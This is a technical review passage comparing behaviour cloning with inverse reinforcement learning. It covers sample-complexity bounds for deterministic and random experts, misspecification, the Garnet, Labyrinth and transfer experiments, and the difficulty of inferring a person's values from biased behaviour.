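Randomness also affects how many recordings a cloner needs as episodes get longer. The older argument considers a cloner that minimises the number of mismatched actions. Suppose it chooses from a finite set Π of policies that contains the expert's, an assumption called realisability. With n recorded episodes, its error rate per step is of order log|Π|/n. The bound given earlier multiplies this rate by the number of steps H and the largest total reward R, which gives

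gap of order R · H · log|Π| / n

If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = H and the bound grows with H². Longer episodes also provide more recorded steps, but steps within an episode depend on one another, so the error rate doesn't necessarily fall.

Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of H by training with log-loss and analysing whole episodes. Log-loss training fits the distribution of whole trajectories, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a deterministic expert, this leads to

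gap ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The proof is based on the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions. The older argument gives a bound that is larger by a factor of H because it counts errors on the expert's states and must then account for the different states the learner visits.

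With 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for success, about 850 recordings guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 for any episode length. Ignoring constants, the older bound requires 9,900 recordings for 100-step episodes and 99,000 for 1,000-step episodes. The improvement depends on sharing parameters across steps, because log|Π| grows with the episode length H if each step has its own rule.

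If the expert and all the candidates are deterministic, a cloner that reproduces every recorded action also gets this rate, even if it wasn't trained with log-loss. But the factor of H can return if the optimiser leaves a few mismatches, whereas the log-loss bound allows for imperfect optimisation.

### Why a random expert costs more

To copy a deterministic expert, the learner only has to rule out policies that disagree with the recordings, but to copy a random one it has to estimate probabilities. If a driver chooses one action 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the estimate after 100 recordings is typically off by about 4.6 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 recordings.

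For a random expert, Foster and colleagues prove a gap of at most order

√(σ² · log|Π| / n) + R · log n · log|Π| / n

where

σ² = Σ E[(V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))²]

adds up, over the steps of an episode, how much the expert's random choices change the expected return. If going left is worth 1 and going right 0, the fork contributes 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the roads are equally good, it contributes nothing. Randomness between equally good actions therefore doesn't bring back the slower rate, although the set of candidate policies may have to be larger to include the expert's way of breaking ties.

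In the worst case, σ² is as large as R². When R = H, the number of recordings needed for a fixed gap then grows with H², compared with H for a deterministic expert. Episodes ten times longer then need 100 times as many recordings, rather than 10 times as many. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in general, even if it can query the expert. The number of recordings needed falls to order H if no single action can change the expected return by more than a fixed amount.

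Reward learning also needs more demonstrations when the expert acts at random. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the bound on the number of demonstrations is proportional to the expert's variance divided by the square of the permitted gap. That bound also depends on the size of the set of candidate rewards, whereas the cloner's depends on the size of the set of candidate policies.

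### What the experiments tested

Foster and colleagues tested log-loss cloning on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and BeamRider, an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed at 1. The gap between the expert's return and the clone's hardly changed with episode length on Walker2d, while on BeamRider it fell slightly as episodes got longer.

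Both experts were originally random policies, but the experimenters made them deterministic for the recordings by always taking the average action on Walker2d and the most probable action on BeamRider. They gave each cloner the same network architecture as its expert, so realisability held. The results support the bound for deterministic experts under favourable conditions, but they don't test the quadratic penalty for random ones. Walker2d has continuous actions, so the worst cases in the previous section still apply to it.

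The gap did grow with length in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy, which must be more complex for longer bracket sequences. They support this by showing that the size of the expert network's weights grew with sequence length.

They also found that held-out log-loss was a good guide to return during a Walker2d training run with log-loss. When they trained with squared error instead, some policies with nearly the same held-out loss had quite different returns.

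### When no candidate fits the expert

Realisability is a strong assumption, and log-loss can fail badly without it. Suppose an expert goes left 99.9% of the time, and the only candidate policies are "always left" and "toss a coin". Over ten steps, the squared Hellinger distance from the expert is 0.01 for always going left and 1.92 for tossing a coin. But a single right turn in the recordings gives the always-left policy an infinite log-loss, so the cloner chooses the coin. The chance of at least one right turn is 63% with 100 recordings of ten steps and almost 100% with 1,000, so more data makes the cloner more likely to choose the worse policy.

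Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this problem in general. They look for guarantees of the form

H²(learned policy) ≤ C · H²(best candidate) + an error that shrinks with n

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance from the expert. For log-loss, C can be infinite when candidates are allowed to give an action zero probability. If the expert's probability for an action is never more than W times a candidate's, C is of order H · log W at a fixed confidence level. They also prove that no method that trains with separate losses for each step can avoid a factor of order H in general, even with unlimited data, although the mismatch in their example is extremely small. Another estimator compares candidates on whole trajectories and keeps C constant, but it is too slow for practical use.

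If the expert's probabilities are available, as when a small language model copies a larger one, Rohatgi and colleagues fix the zeros by mixing a small share of the expert's probability into the candidate's before taking the logarithm.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies reward learners whose candidate rewards include the true reward but whose candidate policies don't include the expert's. In a comparison, the experimenter can build an expert that fits only one method's candidates. A cloner with the same network architecture as the expert can represent the expert's policy exactly. A reward learner has a similar advantage if the expert follows a softmax policy for a reward built from the learner's features.

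### Imitating an expert without the mistakes

Sometimes the goal is to match what the expert would do without mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the recorded expert as a clean expert whose action is replaced, with probability η at each step, by one drawn from a noise distribution. Even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution, the number of recordings it needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

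The exponential growth is easy to understand if one mistake takes the expert off the right path for good. With a mistake probability of η = 0.05 at each of 100 steps, only 0.6% of recordings contain no mistake, so the recordings rarely show what to do near the end of a clean episode. A learner that asks the noisy expert about states from its own episodes can reach these late states more often as it improves. Sriraman and colleagues prove that such queries remove the exponential growth.

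In one experiment, a small language model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. When the expert made no errors, cloning learned fastest. When the expert made an error with probability 0.2 at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first error, cloning learned nothing even after more than a million expert interactions. The new query-based methods reached perfect accuracy.

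The experimenters also created a clean and a noisy expert from one language model by changing its sampling temperature. On the school maths problems of GSM-8K, the model answered 59.89% correctly at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. One of the new methods still learned something useful from the noisy expert, while cloning stayed at zero. Scoring the students by log-loss on the noisy answers would have rewarded them for reproducing the noise.

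### One reward, several temperatures

The same idea works for comparing action predictors with reward learners. The experimenter fixes one reward and one environment, computes Q* once, and generates Boltzmann experts with several values of β (the inverse temperature), plus a deterministic expert. Because all the experts share the same reward, they differ only in how random their actions are.

Varying α in the maximum-causal-entropy model isolates the effect of randomness less well. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the policy approaches a deterministic one as the entropy bonus goes to zero and a random walk as it goes to infinity. But changing α can also change which action is most common, as it did in the six-cell corridor.

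For Boltzmann experts in cell 4 of that corridor, with γ = 0.9, the best attainable scores are:

| β | Expert steps right | Highest action match | Match of the exact model when sampling | Lowest log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 52% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 76% | 76% | 63% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0.11 |
| Deterministic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A 59% match is the best possible for the expert with β = 1, while a 90% match for the expert with β = 10 can still be improved. Similarly, a log-loss of 0.70 is only 0.02 above the minimum at β = 1, but 0.20 is 0.09 above the minimum at β = 10. The report should therefore give the best attainable score beside each model's, averaged over the same test states. For returns, it should include the optimal policy's return as well as the expert's, since a learner can get a higher return than an expert that acts at random.

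Temperature also changes which states the recordings cover. If episodes start in cell 3, the deterministic expert never visits cells 1 and 2, but the expert with β = 1 often does, so a cloner may perform better in those cells after training on the more random expert. Scoring every model on one fixed set of states, as well as on the states each expert visits, helps separate the effect of coverage from the effect of noisy actions.

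Boltzmann experts give an advantage to reward learners that assume the Boltzmann model, so at least one expert should make mistakes in another way, such as taking a random action on 10% of steps. A Boltzmann expert makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, whereas this expert makes mistakes at the same rate in every state. If the reward learner beats the action-prediction model only on the Boltzmann experts, its advantage probably comes from assuming the correct model of how the expert acts.

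## What have experiments with a known reward found?

An experimenter can measure the performance gap exactly by inventing a reward, computing the expert's policy from it and hiding the reward from the learners. Piot and colleagues did this in 2013. They noted that hardly anyone had asked whether estimating a reward is worth the effort, and found that it depends on the form of the hidden reward.

### What the bounds predicted

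They began with theory. Suppose a classifier learns to predict the expert's action, and let ε be the probability that it disagrees with the expert in a state drawn from the training distribution. Then the expected loss of value is at most

2C‖R‖ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ‖R‖ is the largest absolute reward. The number C compares the states the expert reaches later with those in the training data, and equals 1 if the training data follow the expert's long-run distribution of states.

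One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the effect of a single wrong action, which can reduce the return by at most 2‖R‖/(1 − γ), the difference between the best and worst possible futures. The other is the sum of the discounted weights of all the steps at which the classifier could make such a mistake. When C = 1, the bound is the product of these two quantities and ε.

The bound assumes that every mistake does the most damage possible, so it is useful only when the error rate is very small. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, it equals 20,000ε‖R‖. Values lie between −100‖R‖ and 100‖R‖, so no policy can lose more than 200‖R‖, and the bound reaches that figure at ε = 0.01. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a classifier that disagrees with the expert more than 1% of the time. At 0.1%, the guaranteed maximum loss is 20‖R‖, a tenth of the worst possible.

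For the reward learners, Piot and colleagues used the bound for SCIRL, the method that gets its reward from a classifier:

C′ / (1 − γ) · [2‖R̂‖ε / (1 − γ) + ε_Q]

R̂ is the learned reward, ε_Q measures the error in the estimated feature totals, and C′ can be much larger than 1. The expression contains the classifier's error term and adds to it, so Piot and colleagues said that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

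That inference is weak because the SCIRL bound limits how far the expert is from optimal under the learned reward, while the classifier's bound limits a loss under the true reward. A looser upper bound also doesn't imply a larger loss. Their own experiments soon led to a different conclusion.

### Three kinds of reward

The experiments used Garnet problems, which are random MDPs with a chosen number of states, actions and possible next states per action. The generator picks the next states at random and divides the probability among them by cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at random points. Piot and colleagues generated 100 problems with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 next states per action. They set γ to 0.99 and computed the expert's policy with policy iteration, an exact solver.

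Each dataset contained one expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. For every problem and every length they recorded 100 datasets, so each average covers 10,000 runs. They compared three learners:

- a classifier that keeps a score for every state-action pair and picks the action with the highest score;
- SCIRL, which learned from the expert trajectory alone;
- relative entropy IRL, which also received 50 trajectories of ten random steps each.

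Policy iteration then turned each learned reward into a policy. The score was the performance gap, averaged over all states with equal weight and divided by the expert's average value. A score of 0 means the learner does as well as the expert, and a score of 1 means the learner's average value is zero.

The experimenters ran all this with three kinds of hidden reward, then repeated it with altered transition probabilities.

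| Hidden reward | How it was generated | Original dynamics | Altered dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | A normal draw for every state-action pair | Classifier ahead as the trajectory gets longer | Classifier still the better choice |
| Sparse | Between 0 and 1 for at most 2% of pairs, 0 for the rest | Reward learners better than with dense rewards; classifier slightly worse, and weak with little data | With enough data, reward learners beat a perfect copy of the old policy |
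| State-only | A normal draw for every state, the same for all actions | Reward learners ahead | Reward learners beat a perfect copy with less data |

Piot and colleagues suggest that the less informative the reward is about the current action, the more the expert has to look ahead, and that a classifier doesn't account for this. A simple calculation supports them. With dense rewards, a policy that always takes the highest immediate reward averages about 1.16 per step with five actions and 1.54 with ten (the expected maxima of five and ten standard normal draws), while a random policy averages about zero. An agent can therefore collect a lot of reward in a dense problem without considering the future. With state-only rewards, every action in a state gives the same immediate reward, so the expert's whole advantage comes from the states its actions lead to.

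The effect of a mistake also depends on the reward. In a ring of ten states, for example, the right action might move the agent one place on and the wrong action send it back to the start. A classifier that is wrong only in the sixth state still earns a reward on five steps out of six if every right action earns 1, but it earns nothing if only the right action in the tenth state is rewarded. A reward learner that has located that reward can use a solver to find the route to it.

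This is still an intuition. Piot and colleagues say they have no proof of why reward learners do better with some rewards than with others.

### When the dynamics change

To test altered dynamics, the experimenters made 50 new versions of each problem, in which an action could still lead to the same few states but with different probabilities. The classifier's policy stayed the same, while the solver optimised each learned reward again for the new dynamics. The experimenters used a random policy and a perfect copy of the expert's policy from the original problem as reference points.

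A perfect copy of the expert can fail when the transition probabilities change. Suppose action A reaches a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and action B reaches it with probability 0.5, so the expert takes A. If the probabilities change to 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, the copy still takes A and gets an expected reward of 0.3, half of what is available. But if A also gave an immediate reward of 2, as an action might in a problem with dense rewards, A would still be the right choice, with an expected reward of 2.3 compared with 0.6 for B.

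With dense rewards, the old policy remained close to optimal, so a reward learner could improve on it only slightly. With sparse and state-only rewards, the old policy became much worse, and the reward learners did better than a perfect copy of it once they had enough data. More demonstrations can't close that gap for a copier, because copying can at best match the old policy.

The limit on stability applies only to policy-learning methods that keep one policy. A method could instead use the new transition probabilities to choose a new policy without inferring a reward, so Piot and colleagues go too far in concluding that no policy-learning method could be as stable.

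### Was the comparison fair?

The classifier had less information than the other methods in almost every respect. Policy iteration used the exact transition probabilities, old or new, and the expert's true discount factor. Relative entropy IRL also had 500 random steps, ten times the length of the shortest expert trajectory. Piot and colleagues defend the use of policy iteration by saying that SCIRL and relative entropy IRL need it only to measure the quality of the learned reward, not to obtain it. That is true, but the score measures the final policy, which depends on the information policy iteration used.

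Averaging over all states increases the advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over the classifier, as in the motorway test of SCIRL. A trajectory of 50 steps can't visit every state of a problem with more than 50, and the classifier's choice is arbitrary in the unvisited states.

Other aspects of the design helped the classifier. Because the format was tabular, badly chosen features couldn't hurt any of the methods. The expert was deterministic and optimal, so every recorded state had a single correct label. The study doesn't show what would have happened with an expert who makes mistakes.

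The scores are also hard to compare across kinds of reward, so it is safer to compare methods under the same kind. A random policy scores about 1 when rewards are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Sparse rewards are never negative, so under them a random policy collects some reward and scores below 1.

These objections weaken the result for dense rewards the least, because the classifier did better despite having less information. The result for state-only rewards shows only that one trajectory plus the exact dynamics beats one trajectory alone. The inferred reward may account for much of that advantage, but the experiment doesn't measure how much. The failure of the perfect copy also still holds, since it is a fact about the old policy and doesn't depend on what any learner was given.

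### What later theory changed

The 2013 bound made cloning look unreliable over long horizons. Foster and colleagues later removed one factor of the horizon for deterministic experts by analysing whole episodes, but their bound is no more informative about the Garnet experiments. A table with 50 states and five actions has 5⁵⁰ possible policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 80. At 95% confidence, the bound is then about 670R/n, where R is the largest total reward and n is the number of independent episodes. It is informative only when there are more than about 670 episodes, and Piot and colleagues used one.

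Foster and colleagues also show that knowing the dynamics doesn't always help. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, even one given the transition probabilities, has an error of at least order H/n on some reward, where H is the episode length. The exact dynamics therefore probably helped in the Garnet problems because the table was large and there were very few recordings.

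The 2013 theory also lacked a guarantee for reward learners under the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since proved a bound for min-max IRL that provides one if the candidate rewards include the true reward.

The claim that a reward only adds errors also looks different now. *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the two problems can be redefined so that each solution of one corresponds to exactly one solution of the other. The link is the inverse of the optimal Bellman equation:

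R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, b)], with the maximum over next actions b

For any table of scores Q, this formula gives the only reward whose optimal Q-values are Q. If a classifier scores the expert's action highest in every state, the expert is optimal under the resulting reward. The conversion needs the transition probabilities and γ, but it loses nothing in the original environment. In the paper's experiments, algorithms based on this link did better than standard inverse reinforcement learning and action-prediction methods.

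### Why ordinary tests often end in a tie

A model can do well in the original environment for many reasons. If the expert is soft-optimal, even a clone's log-probabilities rank policies correctly there, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the reward itself matters only when the transitions or the discount factor change. A transfer test changes the transitions, so it distinguishes models that performed alike in the original environment.

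Standard benchmarks may be even less demanding than this suggests. In MountainCar, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. For *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) recorded a single episode with a return of −106.45 and replayed its actions in 100 new episodes, ignoring the car's state. The average return was −104.87, better than the −110 at which the task counts as solved. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, they looked up the nearest recorded state at each step and repeated the expert's action. The return was 3,530, against 3,536 for the expert. When a lookup table gets 99.8% of the expert's return, there is little room to measure whether another model is better.

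### Labyrinth

Gavenski and Rodrigues built a benchmark called Labyrinth so that models couldn't succeed by memorising. The model receives a picture of a small maze showing the walls, the start, the goal and the model's position, and moves up, down, left or right. The software puts each wall layout in only one of the training, validation and test sets. For mazes of five by five tiles, each set has 100 layouts. In the main test, the start is always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. Two further tests use familiar wall layouts but move the start, or both the start and the goal.

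Each of the six methods was trained for 1,000 passes over the data. BCO and IUPE learn from recorded states without the expert's actions, by first inferring which action causes each change of state. SQIL uses reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for behaving like the demonstrations. The table gives the share of five-by-five mazes in which each method reached the goal.

| Method | Training mazes | New mazes | New start | New start and goal |
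|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 37% | 2% | 40% | 0% |
| DAgger | 57% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| GAIL | 61% | 3% | 68% | 0% |
| BCO | 70% | 3% | 73% | 0% |
| SQIL | 4% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 5% | 80% | 0% |

The direction of the recorded solutions explains the last column. They all run from the lower left to the upper right, so most of the recorded actions are "up" and "right". A model can learn to favor these actions without learning to navigate, but this stops working when the goal moves.

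The column for new mazes is harder to interpret, because cloning had failed in most of the training mazes too. With 10,000 passes, the same cloner solved every training maze and 34% of the new ones. With a larger image network, ResNet-18, it solved 53% of the new ones. These changes raised cloning's score on new mazes by about 50 percentage points, while the largest difference between any two methods in the original test was five. The ranking in that column is therefore almost no evidence of which learning rule generalises best.

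The remaining gap between 100% and 53% suggests that the cloner hadn't fully learned to navigate. This weakness didn't show in smaller mazes of three by three tiles, where cloning solved 66% of the new layouts and only 53% of the training ones, probably because small mazes share many of their solutions.

Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that pure imitation does better in Labyrinth than methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, a group in which they include GAIL, SQIL and DAgger. But none of the six methods infers a reward and then plans with it in the new maze. A method that did so would only have to learn that reaching the goal tile is good. Breadth-first search, which solves any maze that has a solution, could then find the route. Such a method would probably score 100%, almost entirely because of the search.

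Labyrinth is fairer to action predictors than the Garnet test in one respect. The picture shows the new walls, so the network receives a description of the new environment. The Garnet classifier received only the number of the current state, which was the same before and after the change.

### Averaging over all the rewards that fit

Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so a reward learner that plans in a new environment has to choose which one to use. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* groups existing methods by how they choose. Some pick any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. Others plan for the worst reward that fits, which can make them too cautious. A third group, which includes the paper's own method, minimises the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

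Averaging is easier than it sounds. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so

average of J(π; r) over rewards r = J(π; average of r)

The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the best policy for the average reward, which the paper calls the reward centroid.

The result depends on how much weight each fitting reward gets. It might seem neutral to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but the paper proves that this can make some expert policies more likely than others. It therefore chooses a set of rewards in which every policy under consideration gets equal weight, and finds that the average then has a simple formula. For an optimal, deterministic expert, it is

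- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visited;
- 0 for any other action in such a state;
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in a state the expert never visited.

For a maximum-causal-entropy expert, the average is log π(a | s), apart from harmless rescaling. So the log-policy reward that led the agent to the wrong room in the café example is also the best choice on average, if we average this way and know nothing else about the expert.

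The paper's experiments use a ten-by-ten grid with four arrow actions and a "stay" action. In the new environment the arrows work in reverse, so "left" moves the agent right. In one case the expert moves right for a few steps and stops. The paper compares four ways to carry this behaviour over:

| Method | Uses the new dynamics? | Behaviour in the new grid |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, random in unvisited states | No | Often meaningless |
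| Planning with an arbitrary fitting reward | Yes | Almost unrelated to the expert's |
| Planning with the averaged reward | Yes | Repeats the expert's actions in the states the expert visited |
| Matching the expert's state-action frequencies as closely as possible | Yes | Similar to the averaged reward |

The last method, MIMIC, infers no reward. It finds its policy by linear programming, using the new transition probabilities. Its similarity to the averaged reward confirms that an agent doesn't need a reward to adapt to new dynamics.

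Repeating the expert's actions isn't always what the expert would want. Suppose the expert starts in cell 1 of a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, presses "right" three times and stays in cell 4. With five actions, the averaged reward is 1 for pressing "right" in cells 1 to 3, 1 for staying in cell 4, and 0.2 for any action in cell 0. After the reversal, an agent in cell 1 has to press "left" three times to reach cell 4, and gets no reward on the way. With γ = 0.95, this is still the best plan, with a return of 17.1. With γ = 0.7, its return is only 1.1. The solver gets 2.2 by pressing "right" in cell 1, which takes the agent to cell 0, then going back to cell 1 and repeating this. That policy never reaches cell 4, so it fails if being there was the expert's aim.

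The paper's evidence consists of pictures of policies. It specifies no true reward for these simulations, so it can't report a performance gap or show that the averaged reward is closer to what the expert wants. The arbitrary reward is also a weak baseline. The paper builds it from random numbers for every state and action and treats it as representative of all methods that pick one fitting reward. But practical methods usually restrict the reward to a few features or prefer simple rewards, which rules out most of these random ones.

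### How much of the gain comes from replanning?

When a reward learner beats a fixed clone in a transfer test, it may do so because of the reward it learned or because it can replan with knowledge of the new environment, the access advantage described earlier.

A transfer experiment from November 2026 helps to separate the two. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses tasks with 20 states, five actions, a known reward and ten training environments, each with its own transition probabilities. Each method learned from 100 expert trajectories, and its score is its largest loss over 1,000 new environments. A reward learned in one training environment transfers poorly to all the others in the "even" sets, but well to some and poorly to others in the "uneven" sets. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

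| Method | Demonstrations come from | Replans? | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | One environment | No | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One environment | Yes | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| RIME, which learns one robust policy | Several environments | No | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, taking the environments in turn | Ten environments | Yes | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | Up to ten environments | Yes | 2.9 | 12.6 |

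IRL with demonstrations from only one environment did worse in new environments than a cloned policy that never changed, even though it replanned exactly in each one. Its learned reward fitted the original behaviour but contained arbitrary parts that the demonstrations couldn't correct, and the solver optimised those parts too.

The IRL methods in the three rows replan in the same way and use the same number of demonstrations, so the fall from 18.2 to 3.2 must come from a better reward, learned from more varied demonstrations. But variety also helped without a reward. In the even sets, RIME got most of the same improvement with a single fixed policy. In the uneven sets, RIME did worse than plain cloning and taking the environments in turn was hardly better than cloning. IRL had a clear lead only when the environments were chosen carefully.

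The design suits IRL in other ways. The expert is soft-optimal, as the method assumes, and the method is given the expert's temperature. There are also few enough states to solve each environment exactly. When the training environments all revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well, and cloning was competitive.

The same paper includes a task with 100 random mazes, in which the expert earns a reward for reaching one of three goals and waiting there. When the learner chose mazes by how informative they were, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach a loss that took 100 when it went through the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random. A reward learner can infer from this that all the reachable cells are worth the same, whereas a cloner trained on those recordings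 would only learn to wander.

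## How can models be compared when the expert's reward is unknown?

The performance gap and the distances between rewards both require a true reward, which nobody knows for a commuter, a doctor or a mouse. Hospital records show which treatment a doctor chose, but not how the doctor weighed survival against side effects. Researchers usually test how well a model predicts held-out recordings instead, using log-loss or action match. Good predictions may be all the user wants, but they are much weaker evidence about what the expert values.

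### Good predictions from the wrong motive

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans explain how a reward learner with a wrong model of the expert can predict most actions and still infer the wrong values. In one of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her total reward by 1, or waits, which doesn't change it. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can't get the reward. Alice waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

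Suppose a reward learner assumes that Alice plans optimally, apart from some softmax noise. Its estimate of R then changes as follows:

1. An optimal planner either does the task on day 1 or never does it, because waiting only adds to the penalty.
2. Alice waits on day 1, which suggests that R is small compared with the cost of the work.
3. After six days of waiting, the learner gives a very high probability to R being below 1, so Alice appears not to care about the task.
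4. On day 9 she does the work. The best explanation left is that her choices are very noisy, so the estimate of R returns to roughly where it began.

But Alice may care a lot and still procrastinate. Economists often describe procrastination with hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, and R = 2.4 arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth 2.4/2 − 1 = 0.2 to her. Working tomorrow looks better, at 2.4/3 − 1/2 = 0.3, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. On day 9 she can't postpone any longer, so she does the work, since 0.2 is better than nothing. Any R between 2 and 3 produces this behaviour, so she values the reward at least twice as much as she dislikes the work. When Steinhardt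 and Evans let the learner consider hyperbolic discounting as well, it never became confident that Alice didn't care.

A model in which Alice doesn't care and always waits still matches eight of her nine actions. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring jobs predicts their behavior correctly 99% of the time. The correct model could do worse if it gets a few details of the plan wrong.

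One objection is that the correct model should predict finer details better, such as how the person does the job. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring, because in language modelling, models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built around it.

A learner can also be wrong about what the expert knows. If someone walks to a café without realising it has closed, a learner that assumes full knowledge may infer that they wanted a walk.

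### Reward or planning error?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can't learn how the person plans from the same recordings without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and even knowing it perfectly doesn't rule out any reward, because for every reward some planner leads to the same policy.

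Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
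- The person gets −1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each program needs only the policy and a few extra lines. A sensible account of Alice would also need to specify how strong her bias is and when it applies, so it would probably be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with evidence from psychology but don't prove it.

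Another of their results doesn't depend on that step. If the signs of the correct planner and reward are both reversed, the new pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is about as long in any reasonable programming language. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Alice wants the paper finished, or wants it unfinished and systematically acts against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward learners need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them.

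### What new situations add

A common reply is that a model should also have to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the person with the boring job discovers a shortcut to the goal. They will take it if they want the goal, but carry on if they enjoy the job. Similarly, if Alice's next deadline is on day 5, the procrastination model predicts that she works that day, while the model in which she doesn't care predicts that she never works.

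Such tests rule out many explanations that fit the original recordings, but only if the explanations make different predictions. The sign-reversed pair predicts the same behaviour as the correct pair in every environment, so observing more environments doesn't distinguish them.

Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of new situations, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should offer him cigarettes.

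### Learning the expert's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether fairly weak assumptions are enough to learn a planner and a reward together. They simulated an optimal expert and five biased ones: two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two planners, one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would lead. They also made a noisy version of each, giving twelve experts in total. The experts moved around random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised cells.

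The learner's planner was a neural network that approximates value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP. Gradient descent could adjust the planner, the reward or both. One method learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another method had no known rewards but started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent.

The experimenters planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured the true reward this earned as a percentage of the highest possible. They also tested how often each planner-reward pair predicted the expert's action after the walls had moved. The table averages their results over the experts.

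| Assumed or learned planner | Reward earned, noise-free experts | Reward earned, noisy experts | Reward earned, all experts | Action match after walls moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, fixed as optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% | 59% |
| Network, fixed as Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 80% | 59% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% | 60% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% | 61% |
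| Network, learned from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% | 24% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but its advantage over assuming optimality came from the noisy experts. With noise-free experts, it did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased expert who still reaches the best cell reveals where that cell is, which is nearly all the information the reward learner needs in these grids.

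The gains also depended on the extra assumptions. Without known rewards or an optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost useless. Using an approximate planner also reduced performance. With an optimal expert, rewards inferred using the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support that for noise-free experts, but with noisy ones the exact planner did far worse than either successful learning method.

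The last column directly shows how well the methods predict actions in new situations. The method with a random start had the highest action match after the walls moved, so choosing a model by that score would have selected a useless reward. Part of that method's lead may come from learning how the experts break ties, since several actions are often equally good in these grids.

### A goal-based model against a black box

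*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) compares a reward learner with an action predictor for human-robot interaction (HRI), each trained on different amounts of data. In the paper's driving simulation, a robot car starts behind a human-driven car and tries to pass it. The robot car does best by edging sideways so that the driver makes room, which requires a good model of how the driver reacts.

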